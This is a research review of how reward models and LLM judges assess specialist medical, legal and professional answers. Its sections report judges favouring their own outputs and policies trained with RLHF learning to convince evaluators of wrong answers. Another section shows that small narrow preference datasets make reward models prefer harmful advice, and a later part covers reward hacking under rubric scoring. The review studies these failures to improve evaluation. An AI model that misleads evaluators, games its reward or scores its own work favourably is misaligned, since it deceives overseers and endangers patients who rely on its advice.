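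Some of the errors were serious. One of the family doctors left most of the written comments, and 37 comments from that group describe invented content. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack, although the patients included women in their seventies. Other comments were objections to emergency heart treatments that the record did not support. A hospital has used the model for more than six months to draft notes, which clinicians can edit before saving them.

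### Judges that favour their own answers

Of the judges, GPT-5 agreed least with the physicians in both groups. On the spine pairs that included one of its own answers, it always chose that answer, while the surgeons' agreed choice was always the trained model's. Nagar and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, but the other judges behaved similarly. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 agreed with the surgeons on only 9.1% of these pairs, and MedGemma on 40.9%. Most judges seem to have liked GPT-5's shorter answers more than the surgeons did.

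On the obesity pairs where one of the answers was GPT-5's own, GPT-5 matched the family doctors' agreed choice 72% of the time. The doctors chose GPT-5's answer in 63% of these pairs, so GPT-5 would have matched them only 63% of the time if it had always chosen its own answer. It must therefore sometimes have chosen the other one.

Measuring self-preference properly requires several judges to rate the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is

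bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

This measure does not count a model as biased merely for writing excellent answers, because the other judges will rank those answers highly too. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers near the top.

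Dropping the list of grading criteria did not remove the bias, which still averaged 1.26 places, and revealing the models' names reduced it by less than a tenth of a place. The models may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so they cannot yet rule out that a model is sometimes right about its own answer and the other seven are wrong.

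This bias can affect safety rankings. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety on open-ended questions when it judged the answers itself, and near the bottom when other companies' models judged them. The sample was too small to rule out chance for GPT-5.5 alone, but across the panel, judges tended to favour models from their own provider. The judges were also more likely than clinicians to decide that an answer had expressed suitable uncertainty. Even when all the judges agreed, the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about a quarter of the items.

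Model judges can be stricter than clinicians on safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of language models scored patient-facing health assistants almost one point lower on safety than clinicians did. The panel came within one point of the clinicians' safety score 79% of the time. The clinicians came within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

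*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of language models matched expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did. The comparison is rough because the second group scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300. Both results still show that a well-designed panel of models can agree with clinicians about as closely as clinicians agree with one another.

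### Disagreement among experts

In some fields, experts do not agree closely with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same rubric to rate 360 model-written answers about mental health on eight qualities. The study measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when the scores depend mostly on who is rating. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable reliability.

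The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage. They differed over how much risk to accept and how firmly a model should direct the person, and averaging their scores would hide this clinical dispute. They agreed most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although guidelines there are less prescriptive.

Physicians can agree much more when the question is narrower. In *CLR-voyance*, their kappas were 0.03 and 0.05 when they chose the better answer overall. When they instead judged whether an answer met a particular criterion, kappa was 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family doctors. Part of the difference arises because the surgeons' votes were one-sided, which made kappa a poor measure of their preferences. The family doctors' votes were not one-sided, and their agreement also rose sharply.

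The language models' agreement with the physicians also became more even. On individual criteria, the models matched the surgeons 72% to 79% of the time and the family doctors 76% to 78%. They agreed with the physicians more on accuracy than on communication, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.24 for the main grader. Clinicians evidently agree more about whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than about whether it is well worded.

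### Do clinicians prefer the safer answer?

The largest test of clinicians' preferences comes from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare models' answers to medical questions. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians saw two answers without the models' names, chose the better one and rated answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities. A harmlessness rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

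GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians liked best, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. The gap shows that a developer who picked the most popular model would not have picked the one with the fewest failures. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion about preference, because clinicians in different specialties chose which models to test, and the models answered different questions.

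Failure rates varied widely with the type of question. Answers about electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, failed on harmlessness or accuracy 89.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for reproductive health. Only five of the listed models were given image questions like these, so their failure rates are hard to compare with the others'. The two most popular models were not given any, so images cannot explain the gap between their failure rates of 18.0% and 7.2%, but other differences in the questions might.

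The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but its own table does not support that figure. Across the 12 models listed there, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is −0.06, which is practically zero. The paper refers to 13 models, but the missing one would have to be an extreme outlier to account for the difference. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one.

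Individual votes are better evidence because the same clinician judged both answers to the same question. For 5,168 comparisons, the data include the clinician's ratings of both the chosen and the rejected answer. The published rates imply the following split.

| Chosen answer's rating | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
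| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer was not rated safer in 46.0% of votes, or more accurate in 39.0%, but most of these votes were ties. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose between them on other grounds, which doesn't indicate a preference for less safe answers. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time.

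These percentages probably overstate how well the votes identify safe answers. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, including safety, and one who overlooks a dangerous dose will vote for the answer and rate it harmless. Ratings from a second clinician who had not seen the vote would be a stronger test.

### Clarity, completeness and length

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from different kinds of information. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Ratings of harmlessness and accuracy gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, gave 0.588. Knowing whether an answer refused the request or told the patient to seek further care barely helped to predict the vote.

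The safety ratings fit slightly less well than the surface features (0.551 against 0.588) and explain most of what the surface features explain. Using everything together gave only 0.731. Adding the other features to the safety ratings therefore improved the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings and refusal behaviour to the surface features improved it by 0.14.

Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable in medicine. An answer that leaves out a drug interaction or a warning sign is less complete and less safe, and the trained model in *MedPRMBench* had the most difficulty detecting missing steps. Clarity also affects safety, since a nurse who misreads a confusing instruction may give the wrong dose, but length is harder to defend as a merit in itself.

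The evidence on length is mixed. In the MOOVE data, winning answers were longer on average, and long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Both rates are higher than any model's rate in the paper's main table, so the two analyses must have used different data or definitions, and the size of the effect is uncertain. *MedArena* (2026), which collected votes from 305 clinicians, found no clear effect of length after accounting for other aspects of style. Clinicians tended to prefer answers with bold text, but adjusting for style left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Formatting alone is therefore less likely to determine which models clinicians prefer, though this does not establish that the preferred models are safer.

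### What a vote cannot record

Even if clinicians nearly always choose the safer answer, a reward model trained on their votes can still favour a dangerous one, because it combines every merit into a single score. Suppose it learns about safety from the votes in which the harmlessness ratings differed, where the safer answer won 93% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to an advantage of 2.6 points. An answer that gains 3 points for being clearer and more complete would outscore a safer one. Training a policy to maximise the score would push it towards such answers, so conflicts between safety and other merits could become common, although they are rare among ordinary votes.

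Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction that reverses a vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. The correction noticeably changed the order of the models, and it would remove some misleading preference pairs from a training set. It cannot help when both answers are unsafe. If 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms fail and answers are paired at random, both will fail in about 81% of pairs. Clinicians' votes would still pick a winner in each of these pairs, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score one misreading of the trace above another.

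## Why is specialist content hard for reward models?

Reward models could misjudge specialist answers for at least five reasons. The underlying language model may lack knowledge of the subject. The people who labelled the reward model's training data may have been unable to check the claims, or the data may contain too few expert examples. The judge may lack a fact that determines the right answer, such as an entry in a patient's record. Judging may also require skill beyond knowledge of the subject. These causes need different remedies. For example, more expert labels will not help a judge that has no access to the patient's record. The evidence is strongest for missing knowledge and missing context, because judges often improve sharply when given the fact they need. Most of the studies below involve several causes, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

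### Does the underlying model know the subject?

If missing knowledge is the problem, more capable models should judge better, and judges should be least accurate in the subjects where models give the worst answers. Some earlier results fit this explanation. All five judges in the Chinese legal test were more accurate when given a reference answer, and a reward model's mathematics score on RewardBench 2 depended heavily on its starting model.

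*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do professional work and how well they judge it. Thirty-eight professionals wrote its 80 tasks, which cover physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task asks for a report of several pages, such as an investment memo on how a vaccine alliance raised money from capital markets. The professionals also wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task and marked whether reports by three language models met them. Other experts repeated 1,127 of these judgements and agreed very closely with the originals (kappa = 0.91).

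Language models then made the same yes-or-no judgements on half of the data. Their score, macro-F1, is the average of a judge's score on the criteria that a report met and its score on those the report missed, so a judge cannot do well by always answering yes. The table compares these scores with the weighted share of criteria that the models' own reports met.

| Model and role | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
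|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judging | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judging | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5, writing | 49.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing | 46.8 | 66.3 | 54.0 | 74.2 |

Physics is the clearest success for model judges, even though models wrote their worst reports there, so a subject that is hard to write about is not always hard to judge. In physics and consulting, GPT-5 judged much better than the small Llama model from 2024, as expected if judges are limited by their knowledge. In chemistry and finance, the Llama model did as well as GPT-5, despite knowing far less. Lack of knowledge is therefore probably not the limit in those two fields, and the cause is perhaps ambiguous criteria or inconsistent marks. The reported kappa is a single overall figure, so agreement among the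 chemists may have been weaker.

The criteria also supply much of the knowledge a judge needs. One criterion requires the memo to state that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The judge has to find that statement but does not have to know that the point matters. A reward model that scores a whole memo is not given these criteria, so these results are little evidence of whether it would notice if the statement were missing.

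Reward models can reject some bad specialist advice. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 799 pairs of answers in eight fields, including medicine, law and finance. One answer in each pair gave sound advice, and the other gave plausible but harmful advice of similar length. The Llama-based model scored the sound answer higher every time. But the harmful answers contained deliberate errors written by a language model, and RewardBench 2 found that such errors are easier to catch than unprompted ones.

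### Could the labellers check the claims?

Labellers who cannot check a claim have to judge it by how plausible it sounds. Training on their choices should make a policy's answers more convincing without making them more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reading questions and programming problems with known right answers.

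In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

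Wen and colleagues trained two reading policies, one against a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website, and the other against a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
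|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The readers used their full three minutes both times, so a drop in effort does not explain the extra errors. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

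Later work casts serious doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens of it, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Since the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not recognise a correct answer, there was little to reward except persuasive arguments.

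Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot votes with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the other changes also affected the result.

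They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although about 30% of the programming problems were also cut short. They accept that optimising for approval can mislead people, and note that this has happened in deployed products. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information to imitate hurried human judging, but the original paper does not mention this. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a judge lacks the source text than of how ordinary labellers affect a reward model.

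Specialist content takes a long time to check, which is still a good reason to worry about labels. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of professional work, experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison, but the surgeons in *CLR-voyance* typically chose between long answers within seconds.

### Differences that labellers do not notice

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains mathematically why collecting more labels may not solve the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split between two answers means that they are about equally good. Xing adds two terms to the formula:

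ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = η + β (value of A − value of B)

Here "value" is what a labeller would conclude after careful study. β measures how much of the difference in value labellers pick up, and η covers other influences, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. Suppose A gives the right dose, B gives a dangerous one, and their values differ by 3 points. If η is zero, 95% of labellers prefer A when β is 1, but only 54% do when β is 0.05. In the second case, a standard reward model learns that the two answers are almost equally good.

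An even split can therefore mean that the answers are close in value or that the difference is hidden, and the labels alone cannot distinguish the two. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows in proportion to

1 / (β² δ²)

where δ is the true difference. If labellers pick up a tenth as much of the difference, a developer needs 100 times as many labels. If they pick up none of it, no number of labels is enough.

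Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose labellers compare a correct but dense answer (A), a fluent answer with a subtle error (B) and an obviously poor one (C). 51% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 80% prefer B to C because B is so easy to read. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A and predict that 56% of people prefer B. More labels in the same proportions would only make the reward model more likely to learn this wrong ranking.

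Xing found cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that were too strong to be sampling noise. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but divided groups of voters would too, so the votes do not establish the cause. The theory also gives no estimate of how often specialist labels hide a difference in this way.

### Are there too few expert examples?

A reward model trained mostly on general chat has to extrapolate when it scores a legal or medical answer. If extrapolation is the problem, accuracy should fall on any content that is rare in the preference data. Translating questions into a language that is rare in that data is a fairly clean test, because it changes the language but not the knowledge needed to answer them.

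For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated RewardBench into 23 languages, and people then removed badly translated prompts. Scores fell by about 3% on average for general language models acting as judges, but by more than 8% for scalar reward models and for the implicit rewards of DPO models. Models of similar size also differed in this way. On ordinary chat, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lost 0.6 points as a judge, while scalar models with 8 and 7 billion parameters lost 20.8 and 10.3. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, while Gemma scored between 74.3% and 77.8% in every language.

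Reward models learn mainly from English preference pairs, so a shortage of examples could explain this pattern. The top ten models lost only about 2 points on reasoning, compared with about 6 on chat and safety, perhaps because code and equations change little in translation. But the initial training data for language models also contains less Hebrew than Spanish, so weaker knowledge of the language may be partly responsible. Translation errors also contributed, since better translations raised the scores. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better.

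In law, training on specialist pairs improved three of the four judges that Huang and colleagues built, which suggests that a shortage of examples is part of the problem there too. This result doesn't show that adding a small specialist dataset is safe.

### What 1,000 narrow pairs can change

Puri and Prakash trained their two reward models on just 1,000 preference pairs from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. For comparison, they trained another version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the chosen one was more polite. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising one writer's style. The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher, and its RewardBench 2 score.

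| Test | Before training | Politeness pairs | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight fields of advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Medical advice | 0% | 22.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 13.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Broad open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2 score | 83.8 | – | 78.5 | 79.0 |

Training on harmful medical advice made the model favour harmful legal advice almost every time, though it had seen no legal pairs. Researchers call this spread from one narrow field emergent misalignment, and earlier studies had found it in language models. The transfer was much weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. All eight advice fields use the same kind of pair, so the near-total reversal applies to advice of that kind. The 97.6% figure matches the results for individual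 fields, but the paper also gives 95.5% for the same model.

The language models that the reward models were built from changed less when trained on the same pairs. With DPO, the Llama language model's preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8% to 66.8% on the medical pairs and to 71.2% on the financial ones. The Qwen model's preference rose from 22.5% to about 30% on either set, while the matching reward model exceeded 90%. The comparison is imperfect because Puri and Prakash measured which answer the language models were more likely to write, which also depends on wording.

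The cause appears to lie in how a scalar reward model computes its score. The network turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, taken at the last token, and multiplies it by a fixed set of weights w:

r = w · h = |w| |h| cos(angle between w and h)

Before training, the vectors for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart on average in the Llama-based model. Training on harmful pairs reduced this angle to 3.5°, and training on politeness reduced it to about 4°. Only training on harmful pairs also rotated the vectors so that those for harmful answers were closer to w than those for sound answers, which gave the harmful answers the higher score. Once narrow training has brought the vectors close together, a small rotation is enough to reverse the preference.

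The politeness experiment is closer to what a well-meaning developer would do with a specialist dataset. Its labels were harmless, yet the model began to prefer dangerous medical advice in more than a fifth of the medical pairs. Across all eight fields, the average gap between sound and harmful answers fell from 37.1 points to 3.0. A hospital that trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs about bedside manner could make the model worse at rejecting unsafe advice without changing any safety labels.

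RewardBench 2, the usual benchmark, might not reveal this. The two models trained on harmful pairs lost only about 5 points on it and still scored higher than the untouched Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. Their safety scores fell by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but only to 85.3 and 89.8. After adding specialist pairs, developers need to test for harmful preferences both inside and outside the new field. Real datasets seldom have every label reversed, and nobody has yet shown how many plausible but wrong expert labels would cause a similar shift.

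### Does the judge have the necessary context?

A judge needs the original document to tell whether a summary omits a key fact, and needs to know which state's law applies to tell whether overtime advice is correct. If missing context is what makes specialist content hard, judges should perform nearly as well as experts once they have everything the decision requires. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) offers a good test of this in law and finance.

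A group of 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion had to contain all the information needed to apply it. Its writer gave it a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. For 101 of the questions, two experts and several language models then marked which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

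| Judge | Average kappa with experts | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Two of the three models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Yet even the best models earned only about half of the available points when they answered the full set of questions themselves. A model can evidently apply a professional standard that it could not meet, if an expert has written the standard down. This supports both the missing-context and the missing-knowledge explanations, because a self-contained criterion supplies both context and knowledge. Written criteria also break a broad judgement into narrow ones, which made physicians agree more closely in *CLR-voyance*.

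The rerun of the reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues isolates the effect of context better, because only the passage was missing and restoring it raised accuracy well above chance. In the Australian legal benchmark, the passages were available, but Ministral-8B had to learn to use them. Some judgements therefore require access to a document, but access does not guarantee a good judgement.

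Extra material can also distract a model. On the hardest legal questions in *PRBench*, web search raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses to models relying on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer. These models were writing answers, but a model judging answers could have the same difficulty with a long case file.

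### Is judging a separate skill?

A model may know a subject well and still be poor at comparing two answers about it. If so, the models that perform a task best would not always judge it best, and training on the task would do little to improve judging. Consistent with this, LegalOne-8B did no better overall than a general model of the same size, and some medical models judged images little better than chance.

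In *ProfBench*, GPT-5's reports earned 65.9% of the available marks, compared with 48.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model. But the two were almost equal as judges, with macro-F1 scores of 78.3 and 77.9. Wang and colleagues also found that more reasoning usually brought judges closer to the experts but tended to increase their bias towards particular models' reports.

Besides checking a list of criteria, a reward model usually has to weigh accuracy, completeness and presentation against one another to reach a single verdict. *GDPval* tests this skill on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts compared pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them, and Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

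Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A,

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap understates the difference, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader exceeded that baseline by at most about three-quarters as much as the experts did.

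The grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it favoured output like its own. The results also exclude 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably, for example because they required internet access, so its agreement across all 220 tasks might be lower.

The contrast with *PRBench* suggests that models have more trouble deciding which merits matter most than checking whether each one is present. This reading is tentative because the two tests use different tasks and judges. Experts also find the weighing hard. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review work on which GPT-5 had lost, the professionals judged in about 23% of their ratings that it should have won.

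## What makes reward models better judges of specialist work?

A developer who wants better judgements of specialist answers can improve the labels a reward model learns from, or give the judge more time and information when it judges. If a program can check the answer, the developer doesn't need a preference score. Each option fixes only some causes of error. Much of the evidence comes from testing the judge alone, which is a weak guide to how a policy trained against it will perform.

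### Preference pairs that people have checked

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are ordinary Bradley–Terry models, and their lead on RewardBench 2 comes largely from their data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, annotators checked some pairs by hand, and language models labelled many more, given similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. They then found new pairs to label that were similar to each test pair, adding eight if the reward model had ranked the test pair wrongly and as few as one if it had been right and confident. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

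The second stage involved no people. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This left about 26 million pairs. The filtering mattered more than the volume. In a trial with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve results.

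A smaller experiment, limited to the first round, shows what made the human checks useful. The scores are averages over reward model benchmarks.

| What the annotators worked with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other tools and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

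Two-thirds of the gain came with the last step, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have code run. This is good evidence that unchecked claims weaken ordinary preference data. In a separate comparison, letting language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Carefully prepared data also reduced the bias towards elaborate answers. On the RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5%, up from 49.3% for its predecessor. The Qwen3 version of the same size, trained on the same pairs, scored only 70.1%, so the starting model also matters a lot. The improvement did not carry over fully to specialist work, since the Llama version scored only 70.85% on the Chinese legal pairs.

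Another way to get reliable labels is to recruit annotators who already know the subject. For HelpSteer3, a set of more than 40,000 preference pairs, NVIDIA used specialist annotators for science, programming and languages other than English. The dataset has no separate section for law or medicine, and cost is one likely reason. If each comparison took an hour, as GDPval's comparisons of professional work did, labelling the 39,000 legal training pairs that Huang and colleagues built would take about 20 person-years. A small expert dataset is cheaper, but training on a small dataset can make a reward model worse in other areas. In one case, 1,000 harmless pairs about politeness made a reward model worse at rejecting dangerous medical advice.

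### Training a judge on its verdicts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained generative reward models to reason before choosing. The models first imitated about 8,700 written judgements by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning followed, with the judge itself as the policy. It reads a preference pair, reasons and names a winner, and its reward is

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 if it does not

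A KL penalty keeps the judge close to the model it started as. Nobody grades the judge's reasoning, so training favours whatever reasoning tends to end in the labelled answer.

The judge is prompted to classify each task before comparing the answers. For general chat, it writes weighted criteria and compares the answers against them. For mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. On RM-Bench, the best version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, up from previous bests of 73% and 63%. On the original RewardBench, it scored 90.9%, below the 95.1% of a scalar model with 70 billion parameters.

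Solving the problem first helps only if the judge can solve it. A judge that relies on an outdated rule of law will produce a wrong solution and mark down answers that differ from it. Errors in the labels also distort the training reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for agreeing with the label and −1 for disagreeing, and labellers chose the wrong answer in 10% of pairs. A judge that always chose the right answer would average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while one that reproduced the labellers' mistakes would average 1.0.

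Good data can matter more than visible reasoning. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs a score without writing out any reasoning, yet it averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.9% for the best RM-R1 model, which has four times as many parameters. In the Chinese legal test, reasoning raised or lowered judges' accuracy by less than two points, though those judges had not received RM-R1's training.

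### Sampling several verdicts

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, while a generative one can reason differently on each attempt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek judge built to use this variation. The judge writes principles for the question, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In training, its reward is 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

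At test time the judge does this several times, with the answers in shuffled order, and adds up the scores. If three attempts score the correct answer 7, 8 and 7 and the wrong one 7, 6 and 8, the first attempt is a tie and the third picks the wrong answer, but the correct answer wins by 22 to 21 overall. The team also trained a second reward model to predict whether each written judgement was sound, and counted only the half it rated higher. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

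| Judgements sampled | Counting all | Counting the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight samples, and each further sample takes as much computation as the first. On RewardBench, 32 samples from this 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way.

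Taking the majority verdict from repeated attempts reduces random errors but can reinforce consistent ones. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a question and its attempts are independent, the majority verdict from nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because it relies on the wrong dose, the majority verdict will be right 27% of the time.

The DeepSeek judge was also weaker where answers are plainly right or wrong. It scored 59.8% on that part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and 63.2% with 32 filtered samples, while a scalar model trained on compatible data scored 66.7%. Model-written principles also varied in usefulness. In a preliminary test on Chat Hard, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles, 75.9% with principles it had written and 77.8% when the team kept only those that had led to correct verdicts. That filter requires knowing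 the correct verdict in advance, which fits the finding in law that self-written rubrics gave no consistent benefit while reference answers did.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric written by an expert can supply the missing knowledge directly. A grader marks which criteria an answer meets, and a common formula turns the marks into a reward:

reward = points earned / maximum positive points, clipped to between 0 and 1

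Points earned include deductions for negative criteria. For example, a question might ask how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric might give 5 points for calculating the full deficit of 780 units, 5 for recommending about 150 units at first and 4 for explaining why, for a maximum of 14. It might then deduct 8 points if the answer recommends giving the full amount at once.

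An answer that gets the calculation and the 150 units right, without explaining why, scores 10/14, or 0.71. One that calculates correctly and then recommends all 780 units scores (5 − 8)/14, or −0.21, which clipping raises to 0. A blank answer also scores 0, so training does not favour it over the dangerous recommendation.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that avoids this problem. It awards points for each fault an answer avoids, then divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 22 here. The three answers then score 0.82, 0.23 and 0.36, so the blank answer beats the dangerous one.

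With either formula, good points can make up for bad ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls such scoring compensatory and instead sets a minimum share of the rubric that an answer must cover. Under the clipped formula, an 8-point deduction removes 57% of the marks in a rubric with 14 positive points but only 20% in one with 40, so a long rubric can dilute the penalty for a serious safety fault.

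### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward in medicine and science. Language models used reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 questions per field, and GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers. In the most successful version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, without adding up points. In medicine, this policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than one trained on ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

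HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. In a further experiment, the team trained on part of it and tested on 1,000 other conversations.

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
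| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

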